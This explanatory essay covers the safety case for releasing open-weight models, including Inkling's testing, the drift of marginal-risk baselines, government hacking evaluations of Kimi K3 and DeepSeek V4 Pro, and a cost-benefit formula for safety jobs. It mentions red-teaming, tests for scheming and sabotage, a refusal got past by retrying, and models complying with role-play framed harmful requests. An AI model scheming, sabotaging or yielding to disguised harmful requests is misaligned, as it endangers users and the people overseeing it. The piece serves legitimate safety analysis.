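Meta did not say whether rival open-weight models influenced its decision to publish Muse Spark Open. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, openly relied on a comparison with other open-weight models when it published its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. It released a lighter version, Inkling-Small, on 30 July and explained its reasoning the next day in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

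Inkling accepts text, images and audio. It has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Even the compressed version needs at least 600 GB of memory on specialised chips, so few people can run it at home. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify it and sell the result.

### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

The company's own tests covered three areas, and Inkling and Inkling-Small performed in line with other open-weight models in all of them. It measured what the models knew about weapons and hacking, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. It sent direct requests for harmful content and tested how the models behaved when they could use tools. It also paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio.

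Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI looked for ways to make the model break Thinking Machines' rules for its behaviour.
- Handshake AI tested conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

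Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case abilities, a method it credits to OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) also describes tests of versions with their refusals suppressed. The main weakness it reports is that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests when a user framed them indirectly or as role play. The company judged Inkling "materially below frontier capabilities" on loss of control, and concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

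The model card compares Inkling with other open-weight models on safety and general ability. FORTRESS tests whether a model handles harmful prompts safely and still answers similar harmless ones. Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) and Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) measure general ability.

| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts answered | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
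|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 29.7% | 63.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 77.6% | 90.5% | 26.6% | 56.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 65.6% | 97.2% | 35.9% | 71.3% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | 71.3% | 90.0% | 40.1% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% | 35.9% | 64% |

Inkling handled harmful prompts more safely than the other four, but a capable misuser would remove that behaviour, so the ability scores better support the company's conclusion. GLM-5.2 beat Inkling on every reasoning and coding test in the card, so a misuser who could run either would usually have chosen GLM-5.2. But general ability is only a rough guide to danger, and the card has no audio scores for any other open-weight model. Thinking Machines says it considered whether Inkling's range of inputs, ease of customisation or accessibility made harmful abilities easier to use.

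### Separating dangerous ability from general ability

Thinking Machines would prefer not to depend on comparisons with other models. If a developer could remove dangerous abilities and leave general intelligence intact, it could publish a strong model whatever its rivals had released. The company is interested in doing this by choosing the pretraining data and by changing the model after pretraining. As early evidence, it cites data filtering by O'Brien and colleagues and by Anthropic.

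It calls this an open research question, because a capable model may infer what was filtered out and dangerous knowledge may be hard to separate from ordinary knowledge. The card mentions filtering Inkling's training data for safety "or other objectives" but doesn't list the subjects filtered. Thinking Machines therefore justified the release mainly by comparing Inkling with other models.

### The marginal-risk argument and the rising baseline

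In mid-July 2026, anyone with enough hardware could download GLM-5.2. The argument is that releasing a weaker model therefore gives an attacker nothing new, while keeping it closed would deprive researchers and businesses of something useful.

Let **b** be the danger of the most dangerous open-weight model already available, and **d** the danger of the new one:

**marginal risk = max(0, d − b)**

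A developer that follows this rule publishes whenever the marginal risk is below some tolerance, ε. But each published model can raise the baseline, b, for the next decision. If every release uses the full tolerance, the baseline after n releases is b + nε. In an invented example, the best open model scores 40 on a scale of danger, experts consider 60 unacceptable, and developers tolerate an increase of 2 per release. After ten such releases the baseline is 60, though every developer can truthfully say that its own model added very little.

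OpenAI's researchers warned of this when they tested gpt-oss. Epoch AI has since published scores that show how it might happen. Its Capabilities Index combines many tests of general ability into one number.

| Open-weight model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | May 2025 | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 145.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 |
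| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 |

No model in the table beats the one before it by as much as 4 points, but over eleven months the gains add up to 9.4 points, more than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index does not measure danger, but the scores suggest a practical problem with the rule. Epoch AI's margins of error for neighbouring models overlap, so a developer that compared its model only with the previous one could honestly report no clear increase.

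Thinking Machines could reply that it took none of these steps, because a model weaker than GLM-5.2 in the dangerous subjects does not raise the maximum. That is a good defence of Inkling, but it does not help a developer whose model would lead the field. Even a weaker release can contribute to later ones, because developers train new models on the output of old ones. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models in Inkling's final training phase.

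Another difficulty arises when several companies are about to publish equally dangerous models. If there are three, each can correctly say that its own restraint would change nothing because the other two will publish. Yet if all three held back, attackers would have none of the models. The usual answer is that each company should act on what the others will probably do, since it doesn't control them. That is reasonable, but the argument then depends on a forecast about competitors, and a company that wants to publish has an incentive to predict confidently that the others will too.

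Defences may also improve. A rising baseline does less harm if software owners fix flaws at the same pace, and Thinking Machines argues that a model too risky to publish today may become acceptable later. That argument is more plausible for hacking than for biology. The company admits it has not settled how to measure whether society is ready.

A developer could prevent the drift by comparing each new model with the open models available on a fixed date, or by setting a ceiling that applies whatever others publish. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used both a ceiling, its "High" threshold, and a comparison with rivals. Thinking Machines says that not advancing the dangerous frontier is "important but not sufficient" for release, and it plans to publish the conditions under which it would not release a model. The drawback of a ceiling is that, once a competitor releases a model above it, the cautious developer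 keeps its own model closed even though attackers already have an equivalent.

### Who sets the baseline

The strongest open-weight models of autumn 2026 are Chinese. When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, it claimed only that the model was the strongest American one. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was the best open model at hacking when it ran its tests, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook it in July. If a Western company judges its releases by marginal risk, its standard therefore depends on what developers in Beijing and Hangzhou release.

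Those developers publish little about how they decide. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. It reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI had no published safety framework, and all three received an F for risk assessment. The reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They also credited Z.AI, the only one of the three to answer the institute's survey, with being more open than other Chinese companies. These grades partly measure disclosure, so a company that tested thoroughly in private would still do badly.

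The index did not cover Moonshot. The company published a technical report along with Kimi K3's weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

DeepSeek publishes ability scores, but they make its models look more capable than they are. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's figures, the model was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. In CAISI's tests, some of them private, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. If a developer judges marginal risk against an inflated baseline, its next release will look safer than it is. A safety team should remove the refusals from competitors' models and test them itself.

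Government testers found few obstacles to misuse in these models. UK AISI reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026) that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and that a few more attempts got past the refusal.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 while Moonshot still hosted it, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, days before the weights were due. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attack code or break into networks. The testers used ExploitBench, in which a model must turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

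| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% (average) |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of attack, which is running any code on the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network once in ten attempts. The testers concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone gives it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders, so real targets would be harder.

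Kimi K3 came out about a month after GLM-5.2. A developer that released a model with K3's hacking ability in June would have raised the baseline considerably, but the same release in August would have added almost nothing to it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure how many months open models lag behind closed ones by finding the older closed model that an open one matches. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months since January 2026. UK AISI tested hacking only, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks.

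| Who measured | What they tested | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| CAISI | Five fields, including hacking | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

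The sources also disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. In *Import AI 465* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark took this as a sign that the "lawless openly diffused frontier" is catching up with models that companies can control. But *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap on Epoch AI's general measure widened slightly after October 2025.

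Both can be right, because one is about hacking and the other is an average over many skills. The narrowing in hacking may not last. UK AISI compared open models with closed ones released up to February 2026, before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large gains in April. UK AISI does not claim that open models will repeat those gains.

The true gap may be wider than the public scores suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may underestimate open models, because they often use third-party hosts, which may serve degraded versions. UK AISI thinks its own results slightly underestimate open models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

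The open models are cheaper to run. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker with a weaker model can afford many more attempts.

### Staged release in practice

The lag gives defenders a period in which only hosted models have the newest abilities. Thinking Machines wants to use that period deliberately, by widening access in stages:

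- Selected defenders use the model through an API first, so that they can find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, for example to build filters or tools that repair software.
- Vetted safety researchers study the weights and internal states directly.
- The public gets monitored access, which shows the developer how people try to misuse the model.
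- The developer publishes the weights if the evidence supports it.

Thinking Machines does not treat the last stage as automatic, and it does not say what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next or halt the process. It has a commercial interest in the hosted stage because it sells hosted fine-tuning through its Tinker service. Still, its reasoning is sound, because the host keeps control while customers get most of the benefits of customisation.

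Inkling hardly went through these stages. Outside testers had early access, but the public received the weights on launch day. Inkling-Small came closer, since the company announced it on 15 July but held back the weights for testing until 30 July. Moonshot scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights for about eleven days after the model's launch.

Eleven days was enough for two governments to test one subject and publish a warning, but too short for many companies to repair their systems. Neither government had any evident power to stop the release. A longer monitored stage would have been more useful, but a developer with a four-month lead can't spend a year on the stages and still be first to release the weights. Thinking Machines acknowledges the time pressure and says the stages must move fast enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant.

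### What one developer's restraint buys

The benefit of keeping a model's weights closed depends first on how far the model is ahead of other open models. For Inkling, the benefit would have been close to nothing. Keeping the weights closed might even have done some harm, because businesses that wanted an open model would have used DeepSeek V4 Pro or a similar one, whose default behaviour on harmful prompts was much worse. That would have left ordinary users of those businesses' products less protected without hindering capable misusers.

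Muse Spark is a harder case. Epoch AI scored it at 155.1 in April 2026, 3.5 points above Kimi K2.6. The open models in the table above gained about 0.9 points a month, so keeping Muse Spark's weights closed delayed public access to that level of ability by roughly four months. It made less difference on Meta's own attack tasks, because one open-weight model already did almost as well as Muse Spark.

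A delay of a few months can help a lot if someone uses the time. Software companies can fix many flaws in that period, especially with stronger closed models to help find them. In biology, the delay mostly postpones the danger, though it still has some value because fewer people are able to do harm during those months.

Restraint can also set an example, though the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not follow OpenAI's lead in the weeks after gpt-oss, but a year later Thinking Machines adopted OpenAI's fine-tuning tests. Testing is easier to copy than withholding a model, because a company that tests can still publish its model.

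The leading companies have moved away from withholding models. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. A developer that keeps a model closed sets an example only if it publishes the test result and the rule behind its decision, so that others can apply the same rule.

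Differences between companies' rules also limit the effect. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think tank CFG, says that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. It contrasts Anthropic, which flagged its Opus 4 model as a possible weapons risk in 2025, with DeepSeek, which published an update of R1 that CFG describes as more capable overall. Epoch AI scores R1 slightly lower than Opus 4, at 142.2 against 143.4, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Neither comparison measured weapons knowledge, so neither shows that R1 was as dangerous as Opus 4.

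Whether restraint gives defenders extra months, sets an example or achieves nothing therefore depends on facts that a safety team can partly check. The team can measure how its tampered model compares with tampered versions of the best open models in each dangerous subject, and it can ask whether defenders have plans for the extra time. It has a harder time predicting whether Chinese developers will keep publishing their best models. Alibaba already offers some of its best, such as Qwen3-Max, only through an API, and CFG raises the possibility that the Chinese government will come to see open releases as a threat to its strategic interests. If several of these companies closed their weights, the baseline would rise more slowly, and a Western developer that published a leading model could no longer say that someone else would have done it anyway.

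## How much a safety post at such a developer can change

Someone considering a safety job at an open-weight developer has to weigh effects that have no common unit, such as a slightly lower chance of a dangerous release, a model that answers a suicidal user more carefully, and a useful research paper. Putting them in a rough formula shows which ones the decision depends on, even when the numbers are guesses.

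### A simple estimate

The formula counts what one researcher changes over a fixed period, say two years, compared with what would have happened if the company had hired its next-best candidate or nobody:

**V = D + L + B + R − S − F**

V is the value of taking the post. The other letters stand for:

- D, the harm averted by changing a release decision, when the researcher's work leads the company to withhold or postpone a dangerous model;
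- L, the harm that lasting safeguards delay or prevent, such as a data filter that takes an attacker months to undo;
- B, the harm avoided through safer default behaviour in copies that nobody has tampered with;
- R, the value of research that people outside the company can use;
- S, the harm done by speeding up the developer's models;
- F, the harm done by false reassurance, when the researcher's work makes a dangerous model look safe enough to publish.

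D, L and F all concern the publication of a dangerous model, so they share two factors, H and m:

**D = (1 − m) · d · H**

**L = (1 − m) · s · H**

**F = (1 − m) · f · H**

H is the harm that publishing the model would do if attackers had nothing comparable, minus the benefits of openness. The factor d is how much the researcher lowers the chance of publication, f is how much their work raises it by making weak safeguards look adequate, and s is the share of H that their safeguards prevent on average.

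The factor m is the chance that an equally dangerous open model comes out at about the same time and makes the change moot. If a rival would follow some months later, m should be high but below 1, since a delay is still worth something. A high m reduces F as well as D and L, because a mistaken release does little extra harm when attackers already have an equivalent. B does not depend on m, because a hospital that runs the company's model gets that model's behaviour whatever else is available.

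### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that H is 1,000 units of harm and that the chance of an equivalent open model is 60%. The researcher lowers the chance of publication by 2 percentage points, and their safeguards prevent 1% of the harm. Their work also gives managers some unjustified confidence, which raises the chance of publication by 1 point. Default behaviour reduces harm by 3 units, research reduces it by 4, and the speed-up adds 7. One number differs in each of the other two columns.

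| | Starting values | An equivalent open model is almost certain (m = 0.95) | Managers lean on the safety work to justify releases (f = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, release decision | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| L, lasting safeguards | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| B, default behaviour | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| R, research | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| S, speed-up | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| F, false reassurance | −4 | −0.5 | −16 |
| V, total | 8 | 1 | −4 |

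The middle column resembles the position of a developer whose model trails the best open ones, as Inkling did. Influence over the release has almost no value there, and the job is worthwhile only if the benefits from default behaviour and research outweigh the harm from the speed-up. In this example the benefits and the harm are equal, so the total is near zero.

In the right-hand column, a difference of 3 percentage points is enough to turn a useful job into a harmful one. Nobody can measure f directly, because that would require knowing what the company would have done without the researcher. It is a bad sign if managers quote the safety team's results at every launch but have never changed a plan because of them.

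These cases are of little use for estimating d. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra tests but still published it, and Meta would probably have kept the first Muse Spark closed for business reasons whatever its tests had found. A single team member should therefore assume a d of a few points at most, and less at a company with no rule that could stop a release.

A positive total is also not enough reason to accept the post, because a job elsewhere that produced 9 units of research and had no other effects would beat the 8 in the first column.

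### Published views on taking such jobs

The usual starting point is *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024), a guide by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. The organisation advises against most jobs at the leading companies unless the applicant has great trust in the leadership, because it thinks the main effect of those jobs is to bring more powerful AI sooner. It makes an exception for work aimed directly at catastrophic risks, such as alignment research (making models pursue the aims their developers intend) or designing the rules for safe release. It thinks some of these jobs are among the most valuable anywhere, even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall.

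Safety work can still add to S. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was the method behind much of Llama 2's safety training and has arguably sped up the whole field. At an open-weight developer, the speed-up also reaches competitors, since they can build on the published model or train on its output.

The guide placed Meta behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to the guide, in 2024 Meta had not expressed concern about catastrophic risks or set up teams to work on them, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was a prominent sceptic. Much of that is out of date. Meta has since published scaling frameworks and rated its own model High for weapons risk, and LeCun has left.

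None of those objections to Meta concerned published weights, but publishing weights changes which jobs are worth taking. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is, and it recommends jobs that protect weights from theft. At an open-weight developer, that protection is useful only before release, or for models the company doesn't release. Jobs monitoring customers become less useful in the same way. Jobs that shape the model before release become more useful, because the company can't correct it afterward.

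#### Whether insiders can change anything

Few of these writers expect one employee to change a company's direction. 80,000 Hours says influence over a company's decisions should be a bonus and probably not a main reason to join. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post by a researcher who was about to start on a safety team at a leading AI company, makes the same point and cites OpenAI, where several senior safety staff left in spring 2024 after losing confidence in its leadership. OpenAI had publicly promised their team 20% of its computing power and reportedly did not deliver it. Employees have more power when they act together. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned as chief executive.

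Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, is more hopeful because he sets a lower target. He imagines a company in a hurry that claims to care about AI risk but has only about ten employees who take it seriously. They have little influence, so they can only do work that is cheap, uses little computing power and causes colleagues little trouble. Shlegeris thinks they could still reduce risk substantially by gathering evidence of danger, adding simple safety measures and doing alignment research.

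One objection is that almost every useful measure makes somebody's work harder. Shlegeris is also mainly concerned with models that act against their developers, and many measures against that risk protect the company's own systems. Against misuse of open weights, a small budget allows fewer measures. Ten people could fine-tune a small model to see how dangerous it becomes, check that later training data does not reintroduce material that a filter removed, or publish safety examples for other developers to reuse. They would need a large budget and management's consent to run the kind of worst-case test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

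#### Whether the work is cosmetic

Other writers think safety staff at AI companies work on the wrong things. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* cites John Wentworth, who argues that all the companies' safety research goes to problems that are easy to study rather than hard ones. His criticism concerns the control of very advanced AI, but it also fits open weights. Raising a refusal rate is easy to do and to report, unlike making a safeguard survive tampering. If most of a team's time goes to refusals, L is close to zero and F may be large.

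The same post warns that a company may use a researcher's work for publicity when the work does nothing for safety, or improves the product more than it improves safety. The researcher may not notice at the time, and may later move to a project where the problem is worse. The post's writer took the job despite these risks.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people think it is never acceptable to speed up AI while nobody has a plan to make it safe. They would reject the formula because it lets research and good behaviour compensate for the speed-up, and they would rule out any job with a substantial S.

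#### Whether someone else would do the job as well

According to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, many more people want to join these safety teams than the teams can hire, so the next candidate may be almost as good as the person hired. 80,000 Hours is sceptical of the same argument when people use it to excuse harmful work, because a company that makes someone an offer has judged them better than the next candidate, and high salaries suggest that good staff are scarce.

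Both points apply to every term in the formula. An applicant who discounts the speed-up because a replacement would have caused it also has to discount the good effects. The discount should be smaller at a developer that few safety researchers want to join, because the post might otherwise go to someone with little interest in the risks or stay unfilled.

#### Views and hiring at Meta

Felix Binder, who works on alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wants to shape a model's values and identity early in training, so that they last through later training. This is a promising aim for a company that publishes weights, because people who download a model have little reason to remove good values.

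Early evidence suggests that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data can make a model less misaligned. In experiments Kim describes, this cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and the effect shrank but persisted after the usual post-training. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a team could try this late in a run. Kim cautions that the tests were fairly small, and nobody should expect the effect to survive deliberate attempts to train it out.

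Most safety jobs are less ambitious. Meta has advertised for research scientists to develop alignment techniques, prepare safety data, train models to follow its safety policies, and build evaluation and monitoring tools. Most of this is work on B in the formula. An applicant could ask whether the tools would also measure what a tampered model can do.

Meta has also hired experienced outsiders. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported in June that three founders of the security start-up Virtue AI, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, were joining Meta with other members of their team. 80,000 Hours advises applicants to trust costly actions over statements, and hiring such a team is costly. But Axios reported that Meta wanted to strengthen security around AI agents, which customers will pay for, so the hires are weak evidence of its approach to publishing weights.

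### Doing the same work outside

Anyone can study a published model, so much open-weight safety work does not require a job at the developer. The main exceptions involve work done before release.

| Work | At the developer | At a university, non-profit or government institute |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Can change the flagship model | Can test the idea on models they train themselves |
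| Worst-case test before release | Has the weights and the training tools | Only if the developer invites them |
| Worst-case test after release | Possible, though bad results embarrass the employer | Possible with enough computing power |
| Better default behaviour | Reaches every unmodified copy | Can publish an improved copy, which few people may adopt |
| Public criticism of a release | Risky for the employee | Free, unless they signed a confidentiality agreement |

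*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* says that working inside a company offers a shorter route to impact. An outsider's idea helps only if someone at the company reads it, believes it and changes a plan. An insider has a manager whose job includes persuading the people in charge. Companies also have more computing power, although one commenter on the post thought the companies' systems made small experiments slower.

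Still, according to the same post, most of the promising research programmes in AI safety began outside the companies and moved into them later. Its example is AI control, which Redwood Research developed to keep AI systems safe even if they work against their operators. In open-weight safety, outsiders developed TAR, exposed its faults, built the main benchmarks and ran the *Deep Ignorance* study. The most important inside contribution so far is OpenAI's worst-case test, which needed a leading company's training software and early access to the model.

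Outside evaluators can also disagree with a company in public, and they own no shares in it. Shares matter less at Meta than at some of its competitors. According to the post, Meta's staff can sell theirs on the stock market, whereas employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have had few chances to sell. Employees who can sell their shares easily can leave more easily and have less to lose from a decision that hurts the company.

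The British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out but had no evident power to stop the release, and the American one may no longer run such tests on open-weight models. 80,000 Hours notes that government institutes struggle to recruit because they pay less than companies, so a strong applicant may make more difference there.

A job outside the developer will often be better for someone whose main skill is attacking models, because their results are public, they can test every developer's models, and they do not speed up any developer. Someone who knows how to assemble training data for a large run has no real equivalent outside, because no university pretrains models at flagship scale.

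### Safety research that open weights make possible

Beth Barnes, who leads the evaluation organisation METR, used to think that publishing capable models was very dangerous because nobody can undo it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in February 2025, she said she had changed her mind to a fair extent. She said open models had supported a lot of good safety work and made possible a field of researchers who do not depend on the companies, which gives policymakers independent experts to consult. She had also come to doubt companies that call themselves the only responsible ones and keep everything secret.

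The standard example is DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, which Casper and colleagues credit with letting outsiders do safety research on a model close to the best of its time. Researchers could change the model as well as question it, which a hosted service rarely permits. In 2026, the same kind of access let Hossain and colleagues tamper with 21 models and let 10a Labs trace what happened to stripped copies. In his talk on the survey, Casper said it was "really hard to overstate" how beneficial the research is, even though he regards the risks of open weights as serious.

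This argument has limits. Research needs some strong open models but not every new one, so each further release adds less to science than R1 did. Developers could also give vetted researchers access to private weights, as Thinking Machines proposes, though the developer would then choose who studies its model. Barnes also spoke when open models were much weaker. Even then, she thought it was hard to rule out that better tools or fine-tuning would make a model of that time very dangerous. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated attack on a company network.

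Some of the most useful work also needs more than the weights. Nobody can tell from a finished model which documents its developer removed. Casper and colleagues give this as one reason it's hard to explain why filtering worked in *Deep Ignorance* but had no visible effect in gpt-oss. A safety team can publish what it filtered and how much computing the filter took. It could also publish a copy of the model saved shortly before the end of pretraining, so that outsiders could test ideas such as adding documents about well-behaved AI.

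In the formula, H is the harm of a release minus the benefits of openness, including the research value of the release. R covers only what the researcher adds. For a model with no dangerous abilities, H is probably negative, so a safety researcher who delays its release probably does harm. A team that treats every release as a threat will therefore waste influence it may need when a dangerous model comes along.

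### What to find out before accepting

The size of the estimate depends mostly on four features of the role, and an applicant can ask about each of them.

**A say before pretraining.** A researcher without a say at this stage cannot build a data filter, so L is likely to be close to zero. Early influence also matters because, as Barnes says in *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, a company that has spent a fortune on a model finds it very hard not to use it. She thinks companies should compare their current models with their danger thresholds before they begin a large training run. An applicant could ask whether safety staff have ever changed the data or size of a training run, and who would have to approve such a change.

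**Tests on tampered models.** A team that tests only the released version will get reassuring results about a model that attackers won't use, which raises f. The applicant should ask whether the team has the computing budget to build the most harmful version it can, and whether the schedule leaves time to act on the results before release, since an open-weight developer's later tests can't change the outcome.

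**A written rule that can block release.** Good evidence has little effect on d if nobody has agreed what would count as too dangerous. An applicant can ask which test result would have stopped the company's last release. If nobody can answer, the tests probably don't affect release decisions. The applicant should also ask who can change the rule, since Meta adopted a new framework between promising the Muse Spark 1.2 weights and publishing Muse Spark Open.

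**Freedom to publish.** In the example, a researcher who could not publish would lose all 4 units of R, half of the total. Publication also limits F, because outsiders can check a claim before many people rely on it. Policies differ between teams in the same company. According to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, generally keeps unpublished research to itself, while its alignment science team works more openly with outsiders. Informal limits matter too. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith says he showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before he published it. Applicants should ask for an example of an unflattering result the team has published.

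The answers can change during hiring or after someone joins. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies that steered applicants for risk-reducing jobs towards other work during hiring. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025), but thirteen months later he was arguing for open release. A researcher who had joined Meta in between because of its caution would have needed to redo the estimate.

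Barnes cites the atomic bomb project as a warning, because many scientists joined out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first, and very few left when that danger had passed. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggests watching whether people check that their stated reason for acting still holds, and whether they act differently when it doesn't. For a safety researcher at an open-weight developer, that means writing down at the start what would make the job no longer worth doing, such as the developer ignoring the team's tests and releasing a dangerous model, and keeping enough savings to leave.
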